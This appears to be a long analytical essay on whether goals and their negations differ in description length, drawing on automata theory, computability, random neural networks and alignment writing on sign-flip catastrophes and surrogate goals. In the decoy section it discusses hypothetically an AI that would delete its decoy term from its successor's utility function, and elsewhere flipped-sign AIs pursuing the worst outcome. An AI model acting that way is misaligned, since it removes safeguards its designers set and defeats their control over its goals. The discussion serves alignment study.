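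A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves for the same symbol, and it accepts a string if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states no longer produces the negation, because a string with one accepting and one rejecting sequence is accepted both before and after the swap.

The gap can be large, as it is for the property that some two symbols ten places apart differ. A nondeterministic automaton with 22 states can recognise this property by leaving its first state at some symbol, counting ten places and comparing the two symbols. An automaton for the complement must accept every string made of a ten-symbol block written twice. If two different blocks could lead to the same state halfway through, the automaton would also wrongly accept the first block followed by the second. So it needs at least 1,024 states, one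 for each block. The figure of 1,023 for regular expressions follows because any expression of length s can be converted into a nondeterministic automaton with s + 1 states.

| Automaton with n states | States that its negation can require in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, reads left to right | n |
| Deterministic, moves in both directions | between 2n and 4n |
| Unambiguous | at least roughly n to the power log n, at most roughly 2 to the power n/2 |
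| Nondeterministic | 2ⁿ |

An unambiguous automaton is a nondeterministic one with at most one accepting sequence for any string. Researchers had conjectured that negating one would require only polynomially many states, but *A superpolynomial lower bound for the size of non-deterministic complement* (Raskin, 2017) refuted this. *Lower Bounds for Unambiguous Automata via Communication Complexity* (Göös, Kiefer and Yuan, 2021) then proved the lower bound in the table. As of 2021, there was still a large gap between the upper and lower bounds.

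Negation is difficult for a different reason in deterministic automata that can move back and forth over the string. These automata can reject a string by running forever without reaching an accepting state, and swapping accepting and non-accepting states does not make an endless run accept. Geffert, Mereghetti and Pighizzini showed in 2007 that 4n states are always enough to negate an n-state automaton, and asked whether the negation ever needs more than n. In *A Factor-Two Lower Bound for Complementing Two-Way Deterministic Finite Automata*, Arif (2026) constructed, for every n from 22 upwards, a property that n states can recognize but whose negation needs exactly 2n.

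In Arif's example, every rejecting run goes on forever. The automaton for the complement starts from the accepting configuration and searches backwards through all the configurations that lead to it. It rejects if it finds the starting configuration and accepts if the search ends without finding it. The search always ends because an automaton has only finitely many configurations on a given string. A general program can use unlimited memory, so the same kind of search may never end.

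### Programs that approximate a score from below

For general programs, the gap can be infinite if a description only has to approximate the scores. Suppose the outcomes are themselves programs, and let H(q) be 1 if program q eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. No program computes H exactly, because the halting problem is undecidable. However, a short program can approximate H from below. It runs q, outputs 0 while q is running, and changes the output to 1 if q halts. These outputs never decrease, never exceed the true score, and eventually reach it.

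No program can approximate −H in this way. The true score is now −1 if q halts and 0 if it runs forever. A program that approximated −H from below would eventually output a number above −½ if q runs forever, and would never do so if q halts. One could then find out whether q halts by running it alongside the approximating program until either q halted or the output rose above −½. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rescaling −H or adding a constant makes no difference, because the same argument works with any threshold between the two possible scores.

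If descriptions are programs that approximate scores from below, H therefore has a finite description and −H has none. The wrapper from the earlier proof can still flip the sign of every output, but this turns an approximation from below into one from above. In a format that required approximations from above, only −H would have a finite description. With Alexander and Hutter's POS and NEG keywords, both would have descriptions of the same length.

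Kolmogorov complexity, K, gives another example. A program can approximate K from above by running all programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest one found so far that outputs the string. No program can approximate K from below, because the two approximations would eventually meet and K would be computable. So if a description is a program that approximates a utility function from below, −K, which favours simple strings, has a finite description, but K, which favours complex strings, has none.

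These examples depend on functions that no program computes exactly. If U is computable, so is −U, and a program that computes either one exactly also counts as an approximation from below. The halting question itself becomes computable when limited to whether q halts within a trillion steps.

### Neural networks with random weights

A neural network describes a function by a list of numbers called weights. If the network scores outcomes, its last layer typically multiplies the previous layer's values by the output weights, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. Reversing the signs of the output weights and the bias reverses the sign of every score, so the negated function takes exactly as many weights as the original. Before training, engineers usually set the weights at random, often from a bell curve centred on zero. A set of output weights and the same set with its signs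 reversed are then equally probable, so the untrained network is as likely to compute −U as U.

This symmetry can fail if the network transforms the score after the last layer. A sigmoid, which maps any score into the range from 0 to 1, preserves the symmetry. If it turns a score s into 0.8, it turns −s into 0.2, so flipping the weights still reverses the preferences. A rectifier doesn't preserve the symmetry because it replaces negative scores with 0. If all the original scores are positive, the flipped network gives every outcome a 0.

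Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, studied which yes-or-no functions random networks compute. Their simplest network, a perceptron without a bias, takes n inputs that are each 0 or 1. It multiplies them by random weights and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of input combinations, out of 2ⁿ, for which the output is 1. Mingard and colleagues proved that t is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, provided that positive and negative weights are equally probable. With two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, for example, the four combinations of signs give four different values of t:

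| Weights | Output for 00 | Output for 01 | Output for 10 | Output for 11 | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| −1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value t = 4 never occurs because when all the inputs are 0, the weighted sum is 0 whatever the weights, and the perceptron outputs 1 only if the sum is above 0. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1 in 128, while the function that always outputs 1 has a probability of zero. This perceptron cannot compute the complement of any function it can compute, because the complement would have to output 1 for the all-zero input.

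This asymmetry comes entirely from the rule that a sum of exactly zero counts as a 0. Flipping the signs of the random weights reverses the output for every input except the all-zero one, as the first and last rows of the table show. Mingard and colleagues show that adding a tiny random bias, equally likely to be positive or negative, removes the asymmetry. The all-zero input then gives each output half of the time, and with seven input variables the two constant functions each have a probability of 1 in 256. Coding the input variables as −1 and 1 also removes the asymmetry, since no input then gives a sum of zero for all weights.

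Random networks do favour simple functions. In 100 million random samples of a seven-input perceptron, Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of a function varied over many orders of magnitude, and that the most probable functions were ones that compress well. But this preference need not favour a function over its complement. One of their measures of simplicity is the number of ANDs and ORs in the shortest logical formula for a function, which is at most

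n × (the smaller of t and 2ⁿ − t) − 1.

The limit takes this form because a formula can list either the t cases in which the function is true or the 2ⁿ − t cases in which it is false. The complement has the same limit because it only swaps these two numbers. Adding many layers strengthens the preference for simple functions, and in very wide networks with random biases, the two constant functions each end up with about half of the probability. This symmetry between a function and its complement describes networks before training. Language models also start from random weights, but their training data can favour one of the two.

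### Which goals have the short description

In several of these examples, the short description is about something that happens somewhere, and the long one is about something that holds everywhere. One pair of true statements is enough to satisfy the OR of ANDs, one difference is enough to match the regular expression, and a program's score is settled once it halts. This could make bad goals look simpler than good ones, because if a good outcome is one in which nothing goes wrong anywhere, failure has a shorter description than success in these formats.

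But a good goal can also be for something to happen in at least one case. Suppose a patient has ten possible treatments, where xᵢ means that treatment i is available and yᵢ means that the patient tolerates it. The ten-term formula then describes the good outcome, in which at least one treatment is usable, and describing the bad outcome takes 1,024 terms. Now suppose there are ten hospitals, where xᵢ means that the main generator of hospital i has failed and yᵢ means that its backup has failed. The same formula now describes the bad outcome, in which at least one hospital has lost both generators, and describing the good outcome takes 1,024 terms. Writing the formulas as ANDs of ORs reverses which outcome has the longer description in both examples. The function H doesn't favor good or bad goals either, since the program that eventually halts could be searching for a cure or counting down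 to an explosion.

The format determines whether a utility function or its negation has the shorter description, and these results don't link the shorter description to bad goals. They also give little support to Yudkowsky's argument about the complexity of value, which concerns ordinary code, where negation takes only a few bits. To use them as evidence that bad goals are simpler, one would have to show that an agent's goals are stored in a format where negation takes many bits, and that most good goals have longer descriptions than their negations in that format.

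## The complement of a target and its opposite extreme

Even if a good goal and its exact opposite take about the same number of bits to describe, bad goals can still seem simpler, because "bad" can mean either the exact opposite of good or anything that falls short of it.

Take the ten requirements again, and let the target set contain only the outcome in which all ten hold:

| Set | Condition | Outcomes out of 1,024 |
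|---|---|---|
| Target | All ten hold | 1 |
| Complement | At least one fails | 1,023 |
| Antipode | All ten fail | 1 |

If the ten bits are set by coin flips, the result lands in the complement 1,023 times out of 1,024 and on the antipode once in 1,024, as often as on the target. So the claim that bad outcomes are easy to hit holds for the complement but not the antipode. The result is similar for a looser target of at least eight requirements, which 56 outcomes meet and 968 miss. At most two requirements hold in 56 outcomes. The two counts of 56 are equal because inverting all ten bits turns an outcome that meets k requirements into one that meets 10 − k, but the two sets can differ in probability if some outcomes are more likely than others.

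A universe full of paperclips belongs to the complement. The complement contains almost everything, so naturally some of its members have short descriptions. Someone who wants any bad future can pick the simplest one, but someone who wants the worst future has to find one particular outcome, just like someone who wants the best. The two beliefs about goals therefore only appear to conflict. A good future can take thousands of bits more to describe than some bad future, even though the best and worst futures take about the same number.

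### Pass-or-fail goals and graded goals

Let t be the threshold of the target set and m the lowest score that U gives. If m is below t, the antipode lies inside the complement, and the two sets are equal exactly when U gives every outcome below t the same score.

A pass-or-fail goal always meets this condition. Let P be 1 if all ten requirements hold and 0 otherwise. P and U have the same best outcome, so an agent with full control over the ten bits does the same thing under either. But an agent that maximises −U makes all ten requirements fail, while an agent that maximises −P can choose any of the 1,023 outcomes in which at least one requirement fails.

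A goal can also grade the better outcomes and treat all the others alike:

```
F = lambda x: max(5, x.count("1"))
```

The lowest score under F is 5, and every outcome with five or fewer requirements met receives it. Suppose an agent maximises the negation of each goal and picks at random when several outcomes tie:

| Goal | Outcomes with the highest score | Outcomes with the lowest score | Requirements met, on average, under the negated goal |
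|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 638 | 4.0 |
| P | 1 | 1,023 | 5.0 |

People often describe goals without specifying which kind of function they mean. If "cure the disease" is a pass-or-fail goal, doing nothing satisfies its negation. If it means having as few sick people as possible, its negation requires infecting everyone.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Yudkowsky's remark that an AI optimising human values V is close to one optimising −V is part of an argument about fates worse than extinction. He uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that a general AI's design should be far, in the space of possible designs, from any design that carries this risk.

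An AI that contains an exact description of V breaks the principle in two ways. A memory error, such as one caused by a cosmic ray, could reverse the sign of V, and the AI would then work towards the worst outcome it can describe. The AI is also open to extortion, because the most effective threat against it is the outcome with the lowest value of V, which gives others a reason to make that outcome more likely.

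Yudkowsky does not ask designers to keep the same distance from ordinary extinction, because he thinks nobody could. Most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that kills everyone, so extinction covers a very large region around any AI powerful enough to be useful. A fate worse than extinction requires a system that singles out particular, very bad outcomes. He therefore considers it a narrow target that designers can stay well away from.

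A target can take many bits to describe from scratch but only a few more once a related program exists. Suppose V takes 10,000 bits and the sign flip takes ten. Under the simplicity prior, −V has a weight of about 2 to the power −10,000, so nobody who starts from nothing will reach it by accident. Given a program for V, the ten further bits have a weight of about 1 in 1,024. These weights show that designers who write down V supply nearly all the information needed to specify −V, but they are not failure rates for real machines.

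One participant in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion, objects that a flipped sign would make an AI minimise human value only if the AI had a correct description of human value. Otherwise the AI would use people as fuel and building material, an outcome in the complement but far from the opposite extreme. The participant puts the probability of a catastrophe from a flipped sign near zero, because everything except one bit would have to be nearly perfect. The objection holds for systems with a crude description of human values, but it weakens as designers get better at describing V, since a better description of V is also a better description of −V.

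Reducing Suffering's *near miss*, an essay about AI systems whose goals are almost right, describes the resulting risk as a curve. The risk is about zero if nobody tries to give AI human values, zero if the attempt succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between.

How bad the antipode is depends on what the goal counts. In the running example, a lifeless universe fails all ten requirements, so the antipode is no worse than extinction. It becomes worse if a requirement can be reversed as well as absent, as when cruelty replaces friendship. If each requirement scores +1, 0 or −1, there are 59,049 possible outcomes. The lifeless universe scores 0, and only one outcome, with every requirement reversed, scores −10. Reducing Suffering applies this to ethical theories. If only happiness counts, a universe without happiness scores lowest, and a flipped AI has no reason to create suffering. A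 theory that counts both happiness and suffering has the same worst outcome as one that counts suffering alone.

The essay also works out what a flip would mean for someone who wants to reduce suffering. Suppose the default future contains a millionth of the physically possible suffering. An AI that successfully minimises suffering can remove only that millionth, while a flipped one produces the maximum. Giving an AI this goal then does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a flip is above about one in a million. Someone who wants more paperclips would lose almost nothing from a flip, because the default future contains very few paperclips. Reducing Suffering calls the calculation simplistic and reaches no overall verdict on whether concern for suffering does net harm.

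### A decoy for the flipped system

Yudkowsky considers protecting the AI by giving it the utility function V + W. W is a decoy term that makes the worst possible outcome something meaningless, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular code on it. If the sign of V + W flips, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to print the code instead of threatening to harm people.

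The decoy W protects against a flip only if it competes with −V for resources. Suppose the flipped AI has 100 units of matter and gains one point for each unit it uses to make things worse according to V. If every unit of printed paper earns two points, the AI turns all 100 units into paper. If only the first unit of paper counts, the AI uses one unit for paper and the other 99 to make things worse. The decoy also does nothing if the error reverses V alone, because the AI then maximises −V + W.

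Yudkowsky instead rejects the decoy because the AI would want to get rid of it. The AI could work out that nobody would ever print the code if W did not mark it as terrible, so the best way to prevent the event would be to delete W from its successor's utility function. One could choose an event that deleting W would not prevent, because it would happen at least once anyway. W would then need a carefully chosen weight, so that the AI spends a little effort on preventing the event without neglecting V.

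In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann defends the decoy as a protection against extortion. His example is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. He suggests making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that an extortionist who wants a bigger threat makes a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat against people. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed the idea at CLR in 2016. According to CLR's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Yudkowsky arrived at a similar idea independently.

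Baumann agrees that the AI might want to delete the decoy, or protect it with a second decoy, but he does not think the problem is insurmountable. He suggests that the AI could care about preserving its utility function, though he admits that it is unclear how to build this in. He also argues that the problem disappears for an agent that chooses one policy in advance for every situation it might face. Such an agent takes threats against the sphere seriously if that is the best policy for achieving V, without changing its utility function. This second answer helps only with extortion, because the agent's utility function is still plain V and so contains no decoy when its sign flips.

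Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested the defence against extortion on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements against the user's business, and an equally costly decoy threat, such as burning $100. The model was supposed to give in to the decoy threat as often as it would to the ordinary one. Explaining this in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did using three separate prompts to detect a decoy threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation.

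The three-prompt procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models. It does this by rewriting the threat before the model responds, leaving the model's own goals unchanged. As with Baumann's policy-choosing agent, those goals therefore contain no decoy that could protect against a sign error.

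### Goals with two good extremes

The AI safety researcher Robert Miles asked whether any utility function gives good outcomes when maximised without giving bad ones when minimised. Baumann offers the decoy as one answer and quotes another from Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong's function assigns 1 to an excellent outcome B₁, −1 to another excellent outcome B₂, and 0 to everything else. Maximising it therefore gives B₁ and minimising it gives B₂, though Armstrong adds that this depends on which combinations of outcomes the agent can bring about. One weakness is that an agent that cannot reach B₁ is indifferent between a small disappointment and a catastrophe, since both score 0.

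A better version of the example with ten requirements uses a graded score and adds a flag. The score is f × U, where U is the number of requirements met and f is 1 if the flag is blue and −1 if it is red. The highest score is 10, with all requirements met and a blue flag, and the lowest is −10, with all requirements met and a red flag. Outcomes that meet no requirements score 0. Reversing the sign of the score therefore changes only the colour of the flag in the best outcome.

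An error deeper in the program is more dangerous. If the program counts failed requirements instead of fulfilled ones, the score becomes f × (10 − U), and all ten requirements fail at both the highest and the lowest score. On their own, 10 − U and −U express the same preferences, but they no longer do once multiplied by f. If −U replaces U, the agent still fulfils all ten requirements and chooses a red flag.

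### One label for everything terrible

Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to leave the worst part of the scale out of the AI. An early system would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved, so it would never need a full description of human values. If it learned from examples, the people labelling them would give extinction and everything worse the same label, "bad". Flipping the sign would then not single out any outcome worse than extinction.

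The function F also does this in the example with ten requirements, where it gives the lowest score to 638 outcomes, only one of which fails all the requirements. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a set of AI design principles from a work of fiction, combines the separation principle with a similar rule, which limits utilities to a range from 0 to 1 and requires the system's ordinary outcomes to cover most of that range. The second condition leaves little room on the scale for outcomes far worse than the ordinary ones. The limit alone would achieve nothing, since U/10 also runs from 0 to 1 and represents the same preferences as U.

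The single label causes a problem even if no sign ever flips. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page points out that an AI forced to choose between extinction and something worse would be indifferent between them. The commenter gives the example of an AI refusing the request of a severely ill person who begs to die.

Another commenter doubts that anyone can learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue, because values are mostly comparative. To find out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, one has to compare eating it with not eating it, and to find out whether someone values freedom from pain, compare it with pain. Yudkowsky largely agrees, which is why he thinks early systems should not try to learn human values in general.

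The single label avoids some of these comparisons, because nobody tells the AI which of two terrible outcomes is worse. But the AI may be able to work that out. The code for F contains the code for U, and deleting the "max" and the 5 leaves a function that ranks all 1,024 outcomes. Yudkowsky concedes that simple errors might still lead such a system to V. The label hides less if the ranking of terrible outcomes follows the same rule as the ranking of better ones. For example, if more pain is always worse, examples of mild pain are enough to reveal the rule. But if the worst outcomes are bad for reasons that never come up in ordinary life, the label hides those reasons.

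### Goals with several opposites or none

Once every outcome has a score, the reversed ranking is unique. A goal described in words can have several opposites. The opposite of a strict teacher could be a lenient teacher, an unruly pupil or a person who tries to keep children ignorant. Each of these reverses one feature of the strict teacher and keeps others. Some descriptions have no natural opposite. If somebody ends every letter with a remark about the weather, the only candidate is not doing so, which is the complement rather than an opposite extreme.

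If a character is a list of ten traits with signs, as in the essay on the Waluigi effect, there are 1,023 ways to change at least one sign, and only one of them changes all ten. People who call a villain the opposite of a hero usually mean one of the others, since a well-written villain is often as brave and clever as the hero. So the complete reversal is only one bit away from the hero, but the opposite that people expect may not be.

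Reversing a goal is also ambiguous when the goal refers to the agent itself. Suppose an agent wants people who share its values to thrive and everyone else to suffer, and that reversing this goal gives the agent the values of its former enemies. If "people who share its values" still means the original group, the reversed agent wants its old friends to suffer and its old enemies to thrive. If the phrase means whoever shares the agent's values now, it refers to the old enemies, so the agent wants them to suffer and its old friends to thrive, as it did before the reversal.

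Each reading gives a utility function with its own exact negation, so the constant bound holds for both. The two functions agree until the agent's original values change, so its behaviour before then would not show which of the two it had.

### Gambles without an expected utility

An agent with −U ranks ordinary gambles in the opposite order from an agent with U, but some gambles have no expected utility. The alternating St Petersburg gamble gives a utility of −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility would be the sum −1 + 1 − 1 + …, but the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. Such gambles arise only if utilities have no upper or lower limit.

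Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, proposes an axiom that extends negation to these cases. The mirror image of a gamble replaces each outcome worth x with one worth −x. If one gamble is at least as good as another, the axiom requires its mirror image to be at most as good as the other's. The axiom also covers mirror images that are stretched or shifted along the scale. Goodsell shows that the axiom is consistent with a standard set of axioms for ranking gambles but does not follow from them, so someone can accept the standard axioms and still deny that better and worse are exact mirror images.

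With the axiom, the alternating gamble G is worth exactly −1/2. Half of the time G gives −2, and the other half it gives −2 times the result of a fresh round of G. If G were better than a certain −1/2, then −2 × G would be worse than a certain 1, because multiplying by −2 reverses the comparison. G would then be an even chance of −2 and something worse than 1, which is worse than an even chance of −2 and 1. That last gamble is worth −1/2, so G would be both better and worse than −1/2. Assuming that G is worse than −1/2 leads to a similar contradiction.

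Goodsell regards the axiom as natural and takes results like this one as support for it. The axiom matters for the claim that flipping the sign of every score gives an agent exactly the opposite preferences. The constant bound does not depend on the axiom, since a program can flip the signs whatever the rules for ranking gambles.

### Reversing only some of the terms

A complete reversal is the cheapest large change that anyone can make to a goal. Suppose U is the sum of 100 terms and an error reverses only some of them. A description of the new goal has to identify the reversed terms. There are 161,700 ways to choose three terms out of 100, and the base-2 logarithm of 161,700 is about 17.3, so a typical choice takes about 17 bits:

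| Terms reversed | Possible choices | Bits needed to identify the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 17.3 |
| 10 | about 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44.0 |
| 50 | about 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 96.3 |
| 97 | 161,700 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |

Each row also needs a few bits to state the number of reversed terms and to give the instruction to reverse them. Reversing 97 terms takes about as many bits as reversing three, because one can reverse everything and then change three terms back. Some choices, such as the first three terms or all the terms that concern animals, have shorter descriptions than the table suggests.

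Under the simplicity prior, given U, a particular reversal of three terms is at least 100,000 times less probable than the complete reversal. But there are 161,700 such reversals, and together they are about as probable as the complete one, apart from the few bits needed to encode the number three. The same is true of the other rows, so if the simplicity prior is a fair guide to errors, an error is more likely to reverse some of the terms than all of them.

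If all 100 terms matter equally and do not interact, an agent with three reversed terms still satisfies the other 97. But if one of the three is Yudkowsky's requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the rest, little of value remains. Reducing Suffering describes an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy minds but creates minds with severe mental illness because its idea of happiness is slightly wrong. According to the essay, each mind would probably suffer far less than after a complete sign flip, because the suffering is a side effect and not the goal.

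When the parts of a goal are multiplied instead of added, reversing every part doesn't give the opposite goal. Suppose the value of a life is its length, from 0 to 80 years, times its average happiness, from −1 to 1. The best life lasts 80 years with a happiness of 1 and scores 80, while the worst lasts 80 years with a happiness of −1 and scores −80. The two extremes have the same length and differ only in happiness. Changing the signs of both factors would leave the product unchanged.

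## How large the sets of good and bad outcomes are

In the example with ten requirements, coin flips produce the best outcome as often as the worst. This would change if the odds of meeting each requirement weren't even, or if a requirement could fail in more than one way. Two goals with the same description length could then differ greatly in how hard they are to achieve.

### Optimisation in bits

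Yudkowsky proposed a measure of this difficulty in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a preference ordering and a measure over outcomes, which can be a simple count. One takes the outcome that came about, finds the share of all outcomes that are at least as good, and converts that share into bits:

optimisation in bits = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

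*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such proposals, gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, and a share of 2/8 makes two bits. Each further bit halves the share. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the share becomes the probability of doing at least this well when nobody is trying to influence the outcome. The review calls the probabilities of outcomes in that case the default distribution.

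The formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so U and 3U + 7 give the same number of bits. The second best of three outcomes also gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The review's attempted correction measures each outcome's utility from the worst possible one. This fails because adding an imaginary outcome with a hugely negative utility and no chance of happening can make the result arbitrarily low.

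### Requirements that rarely hold by chance

If each of the ten requirements holds independently with probability 0.1, all ten hold with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, and all ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

| Goal | Result | Probability without steering | Optimisation in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | All ten hold | 10⁻¹⁰ | 33.2 |
| U | At least eight hold | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 21.4 |
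| −U | At most two hold | 0.93 | 0.1 |
| −U | None hold | 0.35 | 1.5 |

Getting the best outcome under U would take ten billion random draws on average, and getting the best outcome under −U would take about three. The programs for U and −U are still one line each, and the number of outcomes in each target set hasn't changed, so the difference comes entirely from the probabilities.

If each requirement holds with probability 0.9 instead, the figures swap, and the best outcome under U takes 1.5 bits. A bridge that has stood for fifty years will probably meet all the requirements for standing tomorrow, and someone who wants it to fall has the harder task. Good outcomes are improbable when their requirements rarely hold by default. Whether that is the case depends on the world and can't be determined from the length of U.

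Yudkowsky also uses the measure to infer whether an optimiser was at work, since an outcome that would be very surprising without one is evidence for one. Suppose an agent always achieves its best outcome. The odds that an agent with goal U is at work, rather than no agent, rise by a factor of ten billion if all ten requirements hold, while the odds of an agent with goal −U rise by a factor of only 2.9 if all ten fail. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that one must also consider what an optimiser would have achieved. If any optimiser would reach at least 100 bits, a ten-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

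### Requirements that can fail in two directions

Many variables, such as body temperature and blood sugar, can be either too low or too high. Suppose the string x records ten such variables, with 0 for too low, 1 for right and 2 for too high, and let U be the number that are right. The Python expression `x.count("1")` from the earlier example still computes U, and a minus sign still negates it.

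There are now 3¹⁰ = 59,049 outcomes. Only one has every variable right, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 have every variable wrong, because each variable can be wrong on either side. If all outcomes are equally likely, reaching the best outcome under U takes 15.8 bits of optimisation, while reaching a best outcome under −U takes 5.8. The difference is ten bits, one for each variable. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in how people see ordinary things, with good things seeming more alike than bad things.

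The earlier example, in which each requirement could be fulfilled, absent or reversed, also had 59,049 outcomes, but only one was worst because the best value was at one end of each scale, whereas here it is in the middle. The worst value can also be in the middle. If ten people are each on the left pavement, on the right pavement or in the middle of a busy road, everyone is safe in 1,024 outcomes and everyone is in the road in only one.

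The worst outcomes can be hard to hit by chance even when they far outnumber the best. Suppose each of ten variables has eleven settings, the sixth is right, and U falls by one for every step away from it. Of the roughly 26 billion outcomes, one is best, and the 1,024 with every variable at either end of its scale are worst. The best outcome takes 34.6 bits and a worst one takes 24.6. The gap is still ten bits, but a random outcome is one of the worst only about once in 25 million times. If U instead counts only the variables that are exactly right, ten billion outcomes tie for worst, and a random outcome is among them 39% of the time.

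### The length of a goal, the length of an outcome and its probability

Someone who calls bad futures simple could mean any of three things. A goal is simple if a short program can score outcomes by it, so K(U) is low. An outcome x is simple if a short program can print a description of it, so K(x) is low. Or "simple" could mean that the outcome is likely to happen when nobody aims at it.

Two strings in Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic information theory* illustrate the difference between an outcome's description length and its probability. One is "01" repeated 32 times, which has a short description, and the other is 64 symbols with no apparent pattern. Sixty-four coin flips are equally likely to produce either string, with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴. If the coin flips are instead used to pick a program for a universal computer to run, the patterned string is much more likely to appear than the other.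 Scholarpedia calls the chance of getting a string this way its algorithmic probability.

The length of a goal limits the length of its extreme outcomes. If the outcomes are finite in number and easy to list, a short program can score them all with U and print the first one with the highest score. So, for some best outcome,

K(best outcome) ≤ K(U) + a constant.

Searching for the lowest score gives the same limit for some worst outcome, so a short goal has both a best and a worst outcome with short descriptions. However, a goal can need a long description even if its best outcome has a short one. For example, an arbitrary assignment of scores to the 1,024 outcomes can take thousands of bits to describe even if its best outcome is ten 1s.

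Neither the length of a utility function nor the length of its best outcome's description determines how probable that outcome is. With a million requirements instead of ten, U is still one line of code and its best outcome can be described as "a million 1s", but coin flips would produce that outcome with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The goal of filling a universe with paperclips and the resulting outcome are also both easy to describe. But this is a poor example of a bad future that happens by default, because no known natural process would fill a universe with paperclips unless some agent wanted them.

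One can also choose the description language to suit the goal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses a construction by John Wentworth that turns a utility function into a probability distribution, which determines how many bits each outcome gets. In the base-2 version, an outcome's probability is proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. For the original ten yes-or-no requirements, the best outcome gets a code of 5.8 bits and the worst gets one of 15.8 bits. Replacing U with −U swaps the two figures. Multiplying U by 2 also changes the code lengths, even though the preferences stay the same, so these bits measure utility on a chosen scale and are a poor measure of how hard an outcome is to reach.

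### Counting goals instead of outcomes

A measure over outcomes describes what tends to happen when no agent is directing events, whereas a measure over goals describes what tends to happen when a capable agent pursues a randomly chosen goal. A universe full of paperclips has almost no weight under the first measure, but under the second it has at least as much weight as the goal of making paperclips.

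Arbital's *Random utility function* defines a measure of the second kind by drawing a program for a utility function from the simplicity prior. The page mentions possible amendments, such as handling programs that never halt, keeping extremely simple programs from taking nearly all the weight, and excluding goals that no physical agent could pursue. It then restates the complexity of value as the claim that, with very high probability under this measure, the attainable outcome that a random utility function ranks highest has almost no value.

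Arbital distinguishes such a function from two others. One is the goal of an agent picked at random from those that actually exist. Evolution may have given many such agents something like pleasure or friendship, so their goals could be much closer to human ones. The other assigns an independent random score to every outcome, so its scores follow no rule and no agent could pursue it efficiently.

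The constant bound implies that the total weight of any set of goals is within a factor of 2^c of the total weight of their negations. So if c is small and the goals that lead to good futures are extremely rare under the simplicity prior, their exact negations are extremely rare too.

The bound does not cover goals that lead to terrible outcomes but are not the exact negation of anyone's utility function. Each of the ten variables can be too low, right or too high, which gives 59,049 possible outcomes. If a random goal has one favourite outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, then the favourite has every variable right in one case out of 59,049 and every variable wrong in 1.7% of cases. In the remaining 98% or so, some variables are right and others wrong. An agent whose favourite has every variable wrong need not have the goal −U, since it may rank the other outcomes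 in any order.

### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He gives examples of goals that include nearly everything people value but leave out one thing. An agent without the human dislike of repetition might replay a single, highly optimised experience until the end of time. An agent that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not whether the feeling was about anything real, would have the feelings without the discoveries or the loved ones. His third example is an agent whose goals don't require anyone to be conscious, though he is unsure whether such an agent is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would remove almost all value from the future, though not every omission would.

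The argument also requires a reason why an intelligent agent would not acquire the missing values by itself. Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind can try new things and learn from them without anything like boredom, because most agents would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. He considers wanting novelty for its own sake a peculiarity of human evolution. Greater intelligence would not lead an agent to judge its goal worthless and replace it either, because that judgment requires a standard the agent doesn't have. Even people who say they would welcome a future full of strange minds with strange purposes are expressing a human liking for variety, which a paperclip maximiser lacks.

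These examples make it plausible that some small omissions are disastrous when an agent pursues the remaining goal without limit. They do not show how common such omissions are. Yudkowsky says that the full defence depends on about three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only the absence of value. Yudkowsky calls the likely result "moral noise" and expects a dull universe tiled with paperclips. The paperclip maximiser's utility function gives no weight to what people value or to making them suffer.

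A rough model shows how "not good" and "anti-good" come apart. Suppose a random goal ignores each of ten human values with probability 0.99, and otherwise is equally likely to favour or oppose it:

| Goal's attitude to the ten values | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ignores all ten | 90% |
| Opposes at least one | 4.9% |
| Favours all ten | about 10⁻²³ |
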